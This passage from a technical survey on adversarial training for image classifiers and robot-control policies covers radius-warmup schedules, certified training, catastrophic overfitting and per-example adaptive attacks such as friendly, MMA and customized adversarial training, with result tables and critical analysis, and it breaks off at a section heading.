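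The MemLoss experiments used ResNet-18 networks and reported AutoAttack results at the best checkpoint, chosen by PGD-20 accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, MemLoss raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.84% to 49.79%, compared with 45.83% for AT, and left natural accuracy almost unchanged at about 83%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by more, from 21.98% to 24.24%, and natural accuracy rose by 2.5 points. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by about two points and natural accuracy fell slightly. Adding the same term to HAT, a 2022 method designed to avoid unnecessarily large margins, brought gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points.

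Mahdi and colleagues varied β for MemLoss and TRADES on CIFAR-10 to check whether MemLoss's extra robustness term simply moved the model along the usual trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. MemLoss had higher robust accuracy than TRADES at similar levels of natural accuracy. They also checked for gradient masking by raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000, which lowered robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%.

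It is less clear that memory explains the gain. Reusing examples from several past epochs worked less well than reusing only those from the last one, which is odd if models gradually forget what they learned many epochs earlier. An adversarial example made for the previous epoch's model is usually a somewhat weaker attack on the current one, so MemLoss, like batch mixing, trains the model on strong and weaker attacks together. Unlike Cai and colleagues, Mahdi and colleagues kept the attack on the current model at ten steps and full radius throughout training, so their gains did not come from a curriculum.

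## 2018 to 2026: enlarging the perturbation radius during training

A larger radius widens the range of changes that the attack searches, whereas extra attack steps do not. The radius is therefore a cleaner measure of difficulty than the number of steps, because a model that resists every change up to 8/255 also resists every change up to 4/255. Most radius schedules use a ramp, or warm-up, in which the radius starts at or near zero, rises to its target over a set number of epochs and then stays there.

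Ramping up the perturbation radius might make training easier, so that a model learns at all, learns faster or trains successfully at a wider range of learning rates. It might also produce a model that is more robust at the target radius than one trained at that radius throughout. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger than for the second.

### Why a large radius can stall training

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the radius changes the loss as a function of the model's parameters. Their simplest example has one parameter θ, one input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, so the model improves as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who can shift $x$ by up to ε raises the loss to

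$$\log\big(1 + e^{\theta + \epsilon |\theta|}\big)$$

With ε = 0.6, the exponent for a negative θ is 0.4θ, and the loss still falls as θ becomes more negative, from 0.69 at θ = 0 to 0.51 at θ = −1. With ε = 1.2, the exponent becomes 0.2|θ|, and the loss at θ = −1 is 0.80. Moving θ away from zero in either direction now raises the loss, so the best model has θ = 0 and gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to any linear classifier once the radius is large enough.

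The proof does not cover deep networks, but their parameters usually start near zero, so a similar problem could arise early in training. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 updates of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At larger radii, the gradients were smaller, the parameters moved less, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. In narrow networks, every unit in a layer can output zero for every image. No gradient then passes through that layer, and the network can only learn a constant output. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw in small networks.

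A large radius also causes trouble late in training. In the one-parameter example, the slope of the loss jumps by ε at θ = 0, because the attacker's best move switches direction there. Deep networks can have such jumps wherever a tiny change in the parameters leads to a different adversarial example. Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gradient of the worst-case training loss can differ between two parameter settings a distance $s$ apart:

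$$\text{difference in gradient} \le a s + 2 b \epsilon$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ bound how fast the gradient changes with the parameters and the image, respectively. The last term remains even when the two parameter settings are almost identical, because their worst-case images can be 2ε apart.

In the last 2,000 updates, models trained at larger radii had larger gradients, so they had not converged. They also ended in sharper minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply. Sharp minima often go with poor accuracy on new data, although researchers dispute the link.

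Gradually increasing the radius directly addresses the slow start. The final epochs use the same radius and loss as constant-radius training, so there is less reason to expect the increase to fix the problem late in training.

### Linear, cosine and periodic schedules

For epoch $d$ and a ramp lasting $D$ epochs, Liu and colleagues defined the linear schedule as

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{lin}}(d) = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min}) \frac{d}{D}$$

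and clipped the result to lie between 0 and the target radius. Take a 10-epoch ramp from 0 to a target of 8/255. The radius is 0 at epoch 0, 4/255 at epoch 5 and 8/255 at epoch 10, and it is still 8/255 at epoch 20. Setting $\epsilon_{\max}$ to 16/255 while keeping the target at 8/255 would end the ramp at epoch 5.

The cosine schedule replaces $d/D$ with $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \cos(\pi d/D))$ during the ramp, so the radius grows more slowly at the start and end. At epoch 2 the radius is about 0.8/255, compared with 1.6/255 on the linear schedule. A fixed PGD step of 2/255 would exceed the radius at that point on either schedule, so the step size needs adjusting too.

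Periodic adversarial scheduling ramps up the radius repeatedly. It divides training into periods, resets the radius and learning rate at the start of each, and saves a model at the end of each. The saved models then classify images as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with resets after epochs 100 and 150, which gave three models. Training takes no extra computation, but classifying an image requires running three networks instead of one.

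They tested each schedule with PGD, the two automatic PGD attacks from AutoAttack, and Square Attack. The robust accuracy below is the lowest average over repeated runs for any of these attacks (all figures in %):

| Data set and model | Natural, constant | Natural, linear | Natural, cosine | Robust, constant | Robust, linear | Robust, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, radius 0.4 | 98.44 | 98.94 | 98.92 | 80.42 | 82.95 | 83.22 |
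| CIFAR-10, VGG | 71.75 | 76.44 | 74.94 | 41.35 | 41.61 | 41.12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ensemble | 71.67 | 78.12 | 76.09 | 43.44 | 44.37 | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.38 | 81.45 | 81.57 | 42.74 | 44.31 | 43.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ensemble | 79.00 | 79.74 | 80.10 | 49.02 | 49.32 | 49.46 |

The clearest gain in robustness is on MNIST, at two to three points. MNIST also provides the best evidence that ramping up the radius makes training easier. Liu and colleagues found that both ramps worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. The ramps sped up training at low learning rates and prevented it from diverging at high ones. Ramping up the learning rate instead did not have similar benefits.

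On CIFAR-10 the ramps did less for robustness. For a single VGG network they raised natural accuracy by three to five points and left robust accuracy roughly unchanged. For a single ResNet-18 they raised robust accuracy by one to one and a half points, but these results come from the last of 200 epochs, when robust overfitting is severe. Under PGD-10, the constant-radius ResNet-18 scored 45.0% and the linear ramp 46.5%. Rice and colleagues stopped training early and reached about 53% with the same kind of network and a constant radius.

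The ensembles' gains come mainly from combining models rather than from the radius schedule. With the radius held constant, moving from one ResNet-18 to the three-model ensemble added more than six points of robust accuracy. Ramping the radius in each period then added less than half a point.

### Training at a radius of 16/255

The case for a ramp should be stronger at larger radii. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius and at twice that. They tested them with GAMA, a 100-step gradient attack that gave results close to AutoAttack's. AWP in the table stands for adversarial weight perturbation, which briefly shifts the parameters to raise the loss before each update, in order to find flatter minima. The last two rows come from a simplified version of their own method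 (all figures in %):

| Training | Natural | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, constant 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 |
| AT, constant 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 |
| TRADES, constant 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 |
| TRADES, constant 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 |
| TRADES with AWP, constant 8/255 | 80.47 | 50.06 | 19.66 |
| TRADES with AWP, constant 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.85 | 15.92 |
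| Simplified method, constant 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 |
| Simplified method, ramp to 16/255 | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 |

Training with AT at 16/255 improves robustness at that radius but lowers natural accuracy by 16 points. Training with TRADES at 16/255 makes the model less robust, even at 16/255. A trade-off between natural and robust accuracy cannot explain this drop in robustness, so the training itself must have gone wrong.

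Part of the difficulty comes from the labels rather than from optimisation. At 16/255, an attack on an adversarially trained network can make a frog look partly like a deer, but training still uses the label "frog". A ramp cannot remove this conflict, because it ends at the same radius. Addepalli and colleagues therefore added two components that take effect once the radius passes 12/255. One lets the prediction on an attacked image move part of the way towards the prediction on a more strongly attacked copy. The other penalises the attack for changing how the image looks, so that the original label still fits.

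Their ramp, over $T$ epochs, is

$$\epsilon(t) = \max\Big(\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{4}, \; \epsilon_{\max} \frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

When the maximum radius is 16/255 and training lasts 110 epochs, the radius stays at 4/255 until epoch 27, passes 8/255 at epoch 55 and reaches 16/255 only in the final epoch. Starting the radius at zero instead made little difference.

The simplified method leaves out the two components, so its two rows in the table differ only in the radius schedule. Gradually enlarging the radius raised natural accuracy by 5.5 points and robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.9, but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by 1.0. On CIFAR-100 it raised all three accuracies, by 6.8, 2.7 and 1.3 points.

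These gains are hard to attribute to the gradual increase alone. The radius on this ramp averages only about 8.5/255 over training, so the ramped model faced much weaker attacks than the one trained at a constant 16/255, and that alone could raise natural accuracy and robustness at 8/255. A fair control would train at a constant radius of about 8.5/255. The closest comparison in the table is TRADES with AWP at 8/255, though some other settings differ. Compared with the ramped model, its natural accuracy is three points higher, its robust accuracy is about the same at 8/255, and its robust accuracy at 16/255 is five points lower. The ramp may therefore offer a good compromise between the two radii. The best evidence that it does more than that is the gain at 16/255 on CIFAR-100, which a weaker average attack does not readily explain.

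*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri et al., 2020) had proposed a cruder schedule, which trains at 8/255 and then fine-tunes for five epochs at 16/255. When Addepalli and colleagues added it to TRADES with AWP, the results at both radii changed by at most half a point. Their full method reached 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a Wide ResNet, compared with 56.17% for TRADES with AWP, at nearly the same natural accuracy. This gain comes from the two added components as well as the ramp.

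### Ramps in certified training

Ramps matter most in certified training, which aims for a proof that no change within the radius can alter the prediction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, replaced the attack with a calculation. The method starts with an interval of possible values for each pixel, from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, and works out the interval of possible outputs for each layer in turn. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, an interval with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ becomes

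$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At the output, the true class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Training lowers the cross-entropy of these pessimistic scores.

The intervals are guaranteed to contain every reachable output, but they can be far too wide because positive and negative weights don't cancel in $|W|r$ as they partly do in $W\mu$. With a common weight initialization, a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies the half-width by about 36 before the activation function. After a few layers the pessimistic scores hardly depend on the image, and training at full radius again favours a constant output.

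Gowal and colleagues therefore raised the radius slowly from zero. Over the same period, they shifted the objective from the ordinary loss alone to an equal mix of the ordinary and pessimistic losses. Later versions of this approach used ramps and training runs of hundreds or thousands of epochs.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the need for long ramps to intervals that explode at the start and an imbalance between active and inactive units. They changed the initial weights, added normalisation to every layer and penalised wide intervals during a shorter ramp. After 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, they certified about 35% of test images at 8/255, more than earlier methods had with the same architecture and much longer training. A better starting point made a long ramp less necessary, which suggests that in this setting the ramp mainly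 helps training get through a bad initial phase.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with the single-step FGSM attack takes much less compute than training with PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM training can work on CIFAR-10 if each attack starts from a random point. Their model reached about 46% robust accuracy under PGD-50. The paper also described catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure in which accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within about an epoch while accuracy under FGSM rises.

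FGSM finds a strong adversarial example only if the loss is close to linear within the radius. Training can lower the FGSM loss by making the model robust, or by making the loss so nonlinear that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless corner of the allowed range. The second outcome is catastrophic overfitting, a form of gradient masking that training itself produces. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) found that a model in this state can classify an image correctly after a full-length FGSM step yet misclassify it after a shorter step in the same direction.

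Doubling the radius doubles the linear part of the change in loss but quadruples the part due to curvature, so single-step training is more stable at small radii. A ramp keeps the radius small for longer, but once the radius reaches its target, the model can learn the same shortcut as in constant-radius training. A ramp should therefore delay the collapse but may not prevent it. It also trains the model on the shorter steps at which collapsed models fail, but only early in training, and Cai and colleagues found that a model can lose its resistance to earlier attacks as a curriculum progresses.

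A more direct remedy is to control the curvature of the loss. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that a random start does not prevent collapse at larger radii. It added a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point differ in direction, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Wong and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, testing a few training images with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy collapsed. That check is worth having whether or not the radius increases gradually.

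### Graph networks and robot control

Radius schedules have spread beyond image classification. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify scientific papers in a citation graph under an attack that alters the papers' features. Their loss penalises any change in the output under attack, so a model that ignores its input would incur no penalty. They increased the radius linearly over 50 epochs and reported that training without this ramp was erratic and lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but they gave no figures for the comparison. The full method raised accuracy on the Cora data set from 16.0% to 41.3% under the attack used in training. This attack is a lenient test, since PGD did considerably more damage on a related data set.

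*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) strengthened attacks on a drone's observations in stages during training. It reported mission success of about 99 to 100% under one kind of satellite-navigation spoofing, compared with 20 to 24% for the best existing robust method. The method also keeps the distribution of the drone's value-prediction errors similar from stage to stage, so the result cannot be credited to the schedule alone.

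Two studies of simulated robots compared schedules directly. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a policy (the rule that chooses the robot's actions) learns from rewards. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, altered the commands sent to a legged robot's joints. They held the size of the change fixed and scheduled its probability $q$. One schedule kept $q$ constant and another raised it linearly. The third adjusted it after each evaluation by

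$$\Delta q = \eta (\bar{R}_n - \bar{R}_{n-1})$$

where $\bar{R}_n$ is a running average of the robot's score. These changes add up, so unless $q$ reaches 0 or 1, it equals its starting value plus η times the total improvement in the average score. The attacks become more frequent when the robot does well and rarer when it does badly. Ayabe and colleagues set the linear schedule so that both varying schedules had the same average $q$, a control missing from the image experiments at 16/255. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 matches an expert policy:

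| Robot and test | Constant, 1M steps | Linear, 1M | Adaptive, 1M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, attacked | 83.5 | 30.7 | 87.9 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| Hopper, normal | 84.3 | 95.1 | 100.2 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| HalfCheetah, attacked | 55.3 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| HalfCheetah, normal | 89.7 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Ant, attacked | 91.6 | 84.6 | 98.2 | 117.7 | 118.5 |
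| Ant, normal | 130.0 | 125.0 | 124.8 | 123.7 | 130.8 |

After one million training steps, the linear schedule is far behind the adaptive one on the attacked Hopper. Its ramp is only a third complete at that point, so training has included relatively few attacks. By three million steps, the two schedules perform about equally under attack, and the adaptive one is 4 to 21 points ahead without an attack. Ayabe and colleagues report results for constant $q$ only at one million steps, so it is unclear whether constant $q$ would have caught up with more training.

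Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, scheduled something closer to a radius. Their robustness budget ε limits how far the robot's physics may depart from the normal simulation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the policy trains for the worst case within it. The self-paced schedule updates the budget by

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t - \lambda \big( C \bar{\beta} + 2\alpha (\epsilon_t - \epsilon_{\mathrm{target}}) \big)$$

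Here $\bar{\beta}$ estimates how costly a little more robustness would be for the current policy, and λ, $C$ and α are positive constants. The second term pulls the budget towards its target, and the first holds it back while robustness is expensive. The table shows the average reward when random noise of size 0.1 disturbs the robot's observations:

| Task | No robust training | Constant budget | Linear ramp | Self-paced |
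|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,280 | 1,041 | 946 | 2,185 |
| Walker2d | 732 | 365 | 545 | 1,071 |
| Humanoid | 208 | 134 | 229 | 333 |
| Hopper | 465 | 39 | 157 | 831 |

The linear ramp beats the constant budget on three of the four tasks, and the self-paced schedule beats both on all four, although its results vary widely between runs on Humanoid and Hopper. But the constant budget is a weak baseline. Satheesh and colleagues deliberately set it high, and it does worse on every task than no robust training. The tests also use random disturbances, which are milder than attacks designed to make the policy fail.

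The self-paced rule has another advantage that has little to do with timing. The budget stops changing when the two terms cancel, at

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{target}} - \frac{C\bar{\beta}}{2\alpha}$$

This is below the target whenever robustness still involves a trade-off. The self-paced policies may therefore have finished training with a smaller perturbation budget than the others, and a well-chosen constant budget might have produced some of the same gain.

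## 2018 to 2020: fitting the attack to each example

A schedule applies the same attack strength to every training image at a time, but images differ in how much change they can tolerate. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups made the attack on each image depend on how the current model classifies it. Friendly adversarial training and progressive hardening stop PGD early. MMA training, instance adaptive adversarial training and customized adversarial training fit the radius to each image.

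Most of these methods were motivated by the worry that the usual radius is too large for some images, so that training on them distorts the decision boundary. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, illustrated this with two classes of points that a straight line could separate with a margin of 1.75 units on each side. Adversarial training at a radius of 1 found nearly the right line, but at a radius of 4 it sacrificed some points and placed the line badly. They saw a related effect on CIFAR-10, where a VGG-16 network trained at a radius of 0.03, about 8/255, classified 66.04% of test images correctly under attack at 0.01, compared with 69.79% for a network trained at 0.01. Both networks scored over 99% on the attacked training images, so the larger radius had hurt generalisation rather than fit. This is a good reason to train at a smaller radius if the attacker's radius is smaller too,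 but it doesn't show that smaller radii help against an attack at 8/255.

### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* proposed training on the weakest adversarial example that the model still gets wrong by a set amount:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) - \min_{y} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) \ge \rho$$

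With cross-entropy, the left-hand side of the constraint is the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The constraint therefore requires a wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's by at least ρ, and the goal is to find the change with the lowest loss that meets this requirement. If no allowed change causes a misclassification, the method uses the one with the highest loss, as AT does.

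In practice, an early-stopped attack called PGD-K-τ approximates this objective:

1. Start from the image and set a counter to τ.
2. If the model misclassifies the current version and the counter is 0, stop.
3. If the model misclassifies it and the counter is above 0, lower the counter by 1.
4. Take a PGD step and return to step 2, up to a maximum of K steps.

If τ = 1 and the model first misclassifies an image after three steps, the attack takes a fourth step and stops. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD. With τ = 0, an image that the model misclassifies without any attack goes into training unaltered.

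Like any weaker attack, the early-stopped one also reduces the influence of the most vulnerable images, even though every instance weight is 1.

The paper gives two justifications for the method. One is that full-strength PGD mixes the classes together inside the network. A small network trained on clean images of birds and deer kept the two classes apart in its seventh layer. PGD-20 mixed their representations heavily, but the early-stopped attack did not. This is a weak argument, because a network that confidently mistakes a bird for a deer will almost inevitably represent it like a deer. The network also had no adversarial training before the attacks, so PGD-20 could do more damage than it would to a robust model.

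The other justification is a theorem that bounds the error under attack by the clean loss plus the friendly loss. This bound is tighter than the same bound with the maximum loss. The proof requires little more than a loss that is at least 1 on every error. A tighter bound also isn't necessarily a better training objective, since the error rate itself is the tightest bound and gradient descent can't use it.

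### A curriculum without a timetable?

Friendly training acts as a curriculum because a more robust model takes more PGD steps to fool. The average number of steps per image rose during training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 90. The attack therefore gets harder as the model improves, without the validation rule of Cai and colleagues or a falling FOSC threshold. Friendly training also needs less computation than AT, since many attacks end before step K.

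The main experiments did, however, raise τ on a schedule. On the Wide ResNet, τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 50 and 90. When friendly training was combined with TRADES, τ rose at epochs 30, 50 and 70. In tests with K = 10, natural accuracy fell steadily as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose, then levelled off at a τ of about 2. The paper recommends values from 0 to 3, so the attack on a vulnerable image never reaches full strength, even at the end of training, whereas dynamic training finishes as standard AT.

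In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) arrived at early stopping independently. They wanted to reduce the natural accuracy lost to AT and keep AT from collapsing at large radii. Their method, adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), likewise starts with easy adversarial examples and makes them harder. They later developed the idea into P-SAT.

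The friendly training paper compared its method with AT and both earlier curricula on a Wide ResNet, using the baseline figures that Wang and colleagues had published for dynamic training (CIFAR-10, attacks at about 8/255, all figures in %):

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Step-count curriculum | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
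| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At 8/255, friendly training has two points higher natural accuracy than AT, with no apparent loss of robustness. At 16/255, it matches AT's natural accuracy, and its accuracy under PGD-20 is four points higher. The paper concluded that robustness need not reduce natural accuracy.

As with dynamic training, differences in training settings could account for a four-point gain. Friendly training used a weight decay (the penalty on large parameters) of 0.0002. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that raising AT's weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a similar network increased robust accuracy from 52.08% to 56.60% under PGD-10 and from 48.72% to 52.19% under AutoAttack, while natural accuracy stayed at about 86%.

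The gains over TRADES, a stronger baseline, are smaller. Friendly training at 8/255 raised TRADES's natural accuracy by 1.7 points, to 86.60%, and lowered its robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points, to 55.98%. At 16/255, natural accuracy was 84.39% and robust accuracy was 57.12%.

Friendly training's clearest advantage over AT is at large training radii. On a ResNet-18, AT's robust accuracy dropped sharply once the training radius passed 0.06, about 15/255, while that of friendly training with a small τ stayed much higher. Above a radius of about 0.075, friendly training's accuracy under PGD kept rising, but both methods had poor accuracy under CW. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the two attacks' adversarial examples. The result may also mean that part of the gain under PGD isn't real robustness.

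### Maximising the margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, began with the quantity that robustness depends on, an image's distance to the decision boundary:

$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x + \delta$$

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training tries to increase this distance for every correctly classified image, up to a limit $d_{\max}$. Images that the model already misclassifies get an ordinary classification loss:

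$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0, \; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ell(f_\theta(x_j), y_j)$$

The distance $d_\theta$ is the result of a search, so it isn't obvious how to compute its gradient. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation δ increases this distance.

The one-dimensional case shows why. Let $L(\delta, \theta)$ be the CW margin after the attacker shifts the image by δ. The boundary lies where $L(d, \theta) = 0$, and differentiating this equation gives

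$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{\partial L / \partial \theta}{\partial L / \partial \delta} \quad \text{at } \delta = d$$

The loss is rising as it crosses zero, so the denominator is positive, and any small change in θ that lowers the loss at that point moves the boundary outwards. For example, if $L = 2\delta - 6$, the boundary is at $\delta = 3$. An update that lowers the loss by 1 gives $L = 2\delta - 7$, which moves the boundary to $\delta = 3.5$.

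Lowering the loss at a fixed radius carries no such guarantee. If AT uses a radius of 5 on the same image, the loss is 4. An update that changes the function to $\delta - 2$ reduces that loss to 3 but also moves the boundary inwards, from 3 to 2. Ding and colleagues showed that AT raises a lower bound on the distance to the boundary when its fixed radius is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound when the radius is larger. This may be why ramping up the radius helps when the final radius is large. In their experiments, AT at a constant 24/255 failed to learn, with 10.90% natural accuracy, while a 50-epoch ramp to the same radius reached 58.36%.

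The proof of the exact gradient formula assumes smooth functions and a single shortest perturbation. Ding and colleagues proved a weaker version for networks whose loss has kinks. In practice the algorithm only approximates the shortest perturbation. It runs PGD at the radius stored for the image, then searches for the crossing point along the line from the original image through the attacked one. It stores the distance to that point as the starting radius for next time.

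The search uses a smoothed CW margin that is zero when the true class has probability one half. Almost every attacked image in MMA training therefore has a loss near log 2, or 0.69, and cross-entropy mostly loses its usual weighting towards hard examples. Training on these images alone flattened the loss around each image, which made it hard for PGD to find the boundary, so Ding and colleagues gave the clean loss a third of the weight.

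MMA training did help the most vulnerable training images. In a version that measured Euclidean distance, 37.8% of sampled training images ended AT within 0.05 of the decision boundary, compared with 20.4% for MMA. On test images with the usual per-pixel limit, the results were mixed. An image counts as robust here only if it survives 320 PGD attacks, most of them designed against other models (CIFAR-10, all figures in %):

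| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 8/255 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| AT, 16/255 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| AT, ramp to 16/255 | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 |
| MMA, limit 12/255 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, limit 20/255 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA, limit 32/255 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

With a limit of 20/255, MMA has slightly higher accuracy than AT on natural examples and against attacks at 8/255, and is four points ahead at 16/255. It is also far less sensitive to its main setting than AT is. These properties are useful to a defender who doesn't know the attacker's radius. At 8/255, however, TRADES beats every version of MMA by more than five points. Croce and Hein later measured 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack for the MMA model with the 32/255 limit, below the 44.04% of the original AT model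 from Mądry and colleagues, though the AT network was larger.

This pattern makes sense because moving the boundary from 1/255 to 5/255 away from an image increases the average distance but not robust accuracy at 8/255.

### A stored radius for each image

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) aimed instead to recover natural accuracy at a given level of robustness. They argued that the 8/255 range around some bird images contains images that look like deer, so a model that resists every change within that range must misclassify real deer.

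Their method trains at one radius for the first few epochs, usually ten, because a newly initialised model would fail on nearly everything and drive all the radii towards zero. After that, it updates the radius $\epsilon_i$ of each image as follows:

1. Attack the image at $\epsilon_i + \gamma$. If the model still classifies it correctly, this larger radius becomes the candidate.
2. Otherwise attack at $\epsilon_i$, and keep that value as the candidate if the model survives.
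3. If both attacks succeed, the candidate is $\epsilon_i - \gamma$.
4. Move $\epsilon_i$ a fraction β of the way towards the candidate.

The model then trains on attacked versions of the images it classifies correctly when clean, and on clean versions of the rest. The images that had small radii were often ambiguous to people too.

On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26% for a ResNet-18, while robust accuracy under PGD-1000 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, the same network gained 8.8 points of natural accuracy and lost 2.8 points of robust accuracy. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34% and robust accuracy from 44.84% to 46.54%, although another table in the paper gives the natural accuracy as 90.67%.

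Balaji and colleagues also ran the control that most work of this kind lacks. They trained AT models at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255, plotted natural against robust accuracy, and found that their method lay above the resulting curve. This is direct evidence of a better trade-off, but the curve was low, so the result doesn't imply that the method would beat a stronger AT baseline. Under PGD-10 with five restarts, their ResNet-18 trained with AT scored 43.79%, while early-stopped AT on the same type of network scored 53.58% in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, at nearly the same natural accuracy.

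On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained with their method against one trained at a constant radius of 16/255. Their method raised natural accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%. However, it lowered robust accuracy by five points at 12/255, and from 35.82% to 22.72% at 16/255. Training at a constant radius somewhere below 16/255 might have produced much the same results.

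### Customized adversarial training

Cheng and colleagues used a simpler rule for the radius. Each image's radius $\epsilon_i$ starts at zero. At each visit, the algorithm attacks the image at $\epsilon_i + \eta$ and raises the radius to that value only if the attack fails. With η = 0.005 and a cap of 8/255, if every attack on an image fails, its radius reaches the cap on the seventh visit. The same attack also produces the training example, so the rule adds almost no computation.

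They also softened the labels. An image halfway between two classes should get a prediction of about 50% for each, they argued, so an image attacked at a larger radius should have a less certain label:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\, u$$

Here $y_i$ gives the true class a probability of 1, and $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. With $c = 10$ and a radius of 8/255, the true class gets 69% plus a random share of the other 31%. This is label smoothing with a strength proportional to the radius.

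The reported results were much better than any others at the time. A Wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy reached 93.48% natural accuracy and 73.38% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 58.56% robust accuracy for the best competing method in the comparison. Under CW, the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy was only 61.88%. Cheng and colleagues then added the CW margin to the training loss, which raised this to 71.67% but lowered natural accuracy to 89.61%.

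Several results suggest that much of this gain is not real. Changing the attack's loss lowered the cross-entropy model's accuracy by more than 11 points, and the gap nearly vanished once training included the loss used in the test, as one would expect if the model had adapted to particular attacks. In an ablation on VGG-16, neither the individual radii nor the label smoothing raised robust accuracy much alone, and the large gain appeared only when both were used.

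A flaw in the training attack could help explain this. As published, the attack maximises the loss against the softened label. If the model gives the true class 90% and the label gives it 72%, the attack can raise the loss by making the model even more confident in the true class. The attack then fails and the radius grows, whether or not the image is robust.

Label smoothing is also known to mislead attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that the robustness it produces is incomplete and breaks down under attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points. Within AT, moderate smoothing seems to help a little. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* measured gains of up to 0.8 points under AutoAttack, far less than the 15 that Cheng and colleagues reported under PGD. They also tested attacks transferred from ordinary networks and PGD with up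 to 500 steps, which lowered accuracy by only about two points. Neither test rules out gradient masking, and their paper reports no AutoAttack results.

### The trade under AutoAttack

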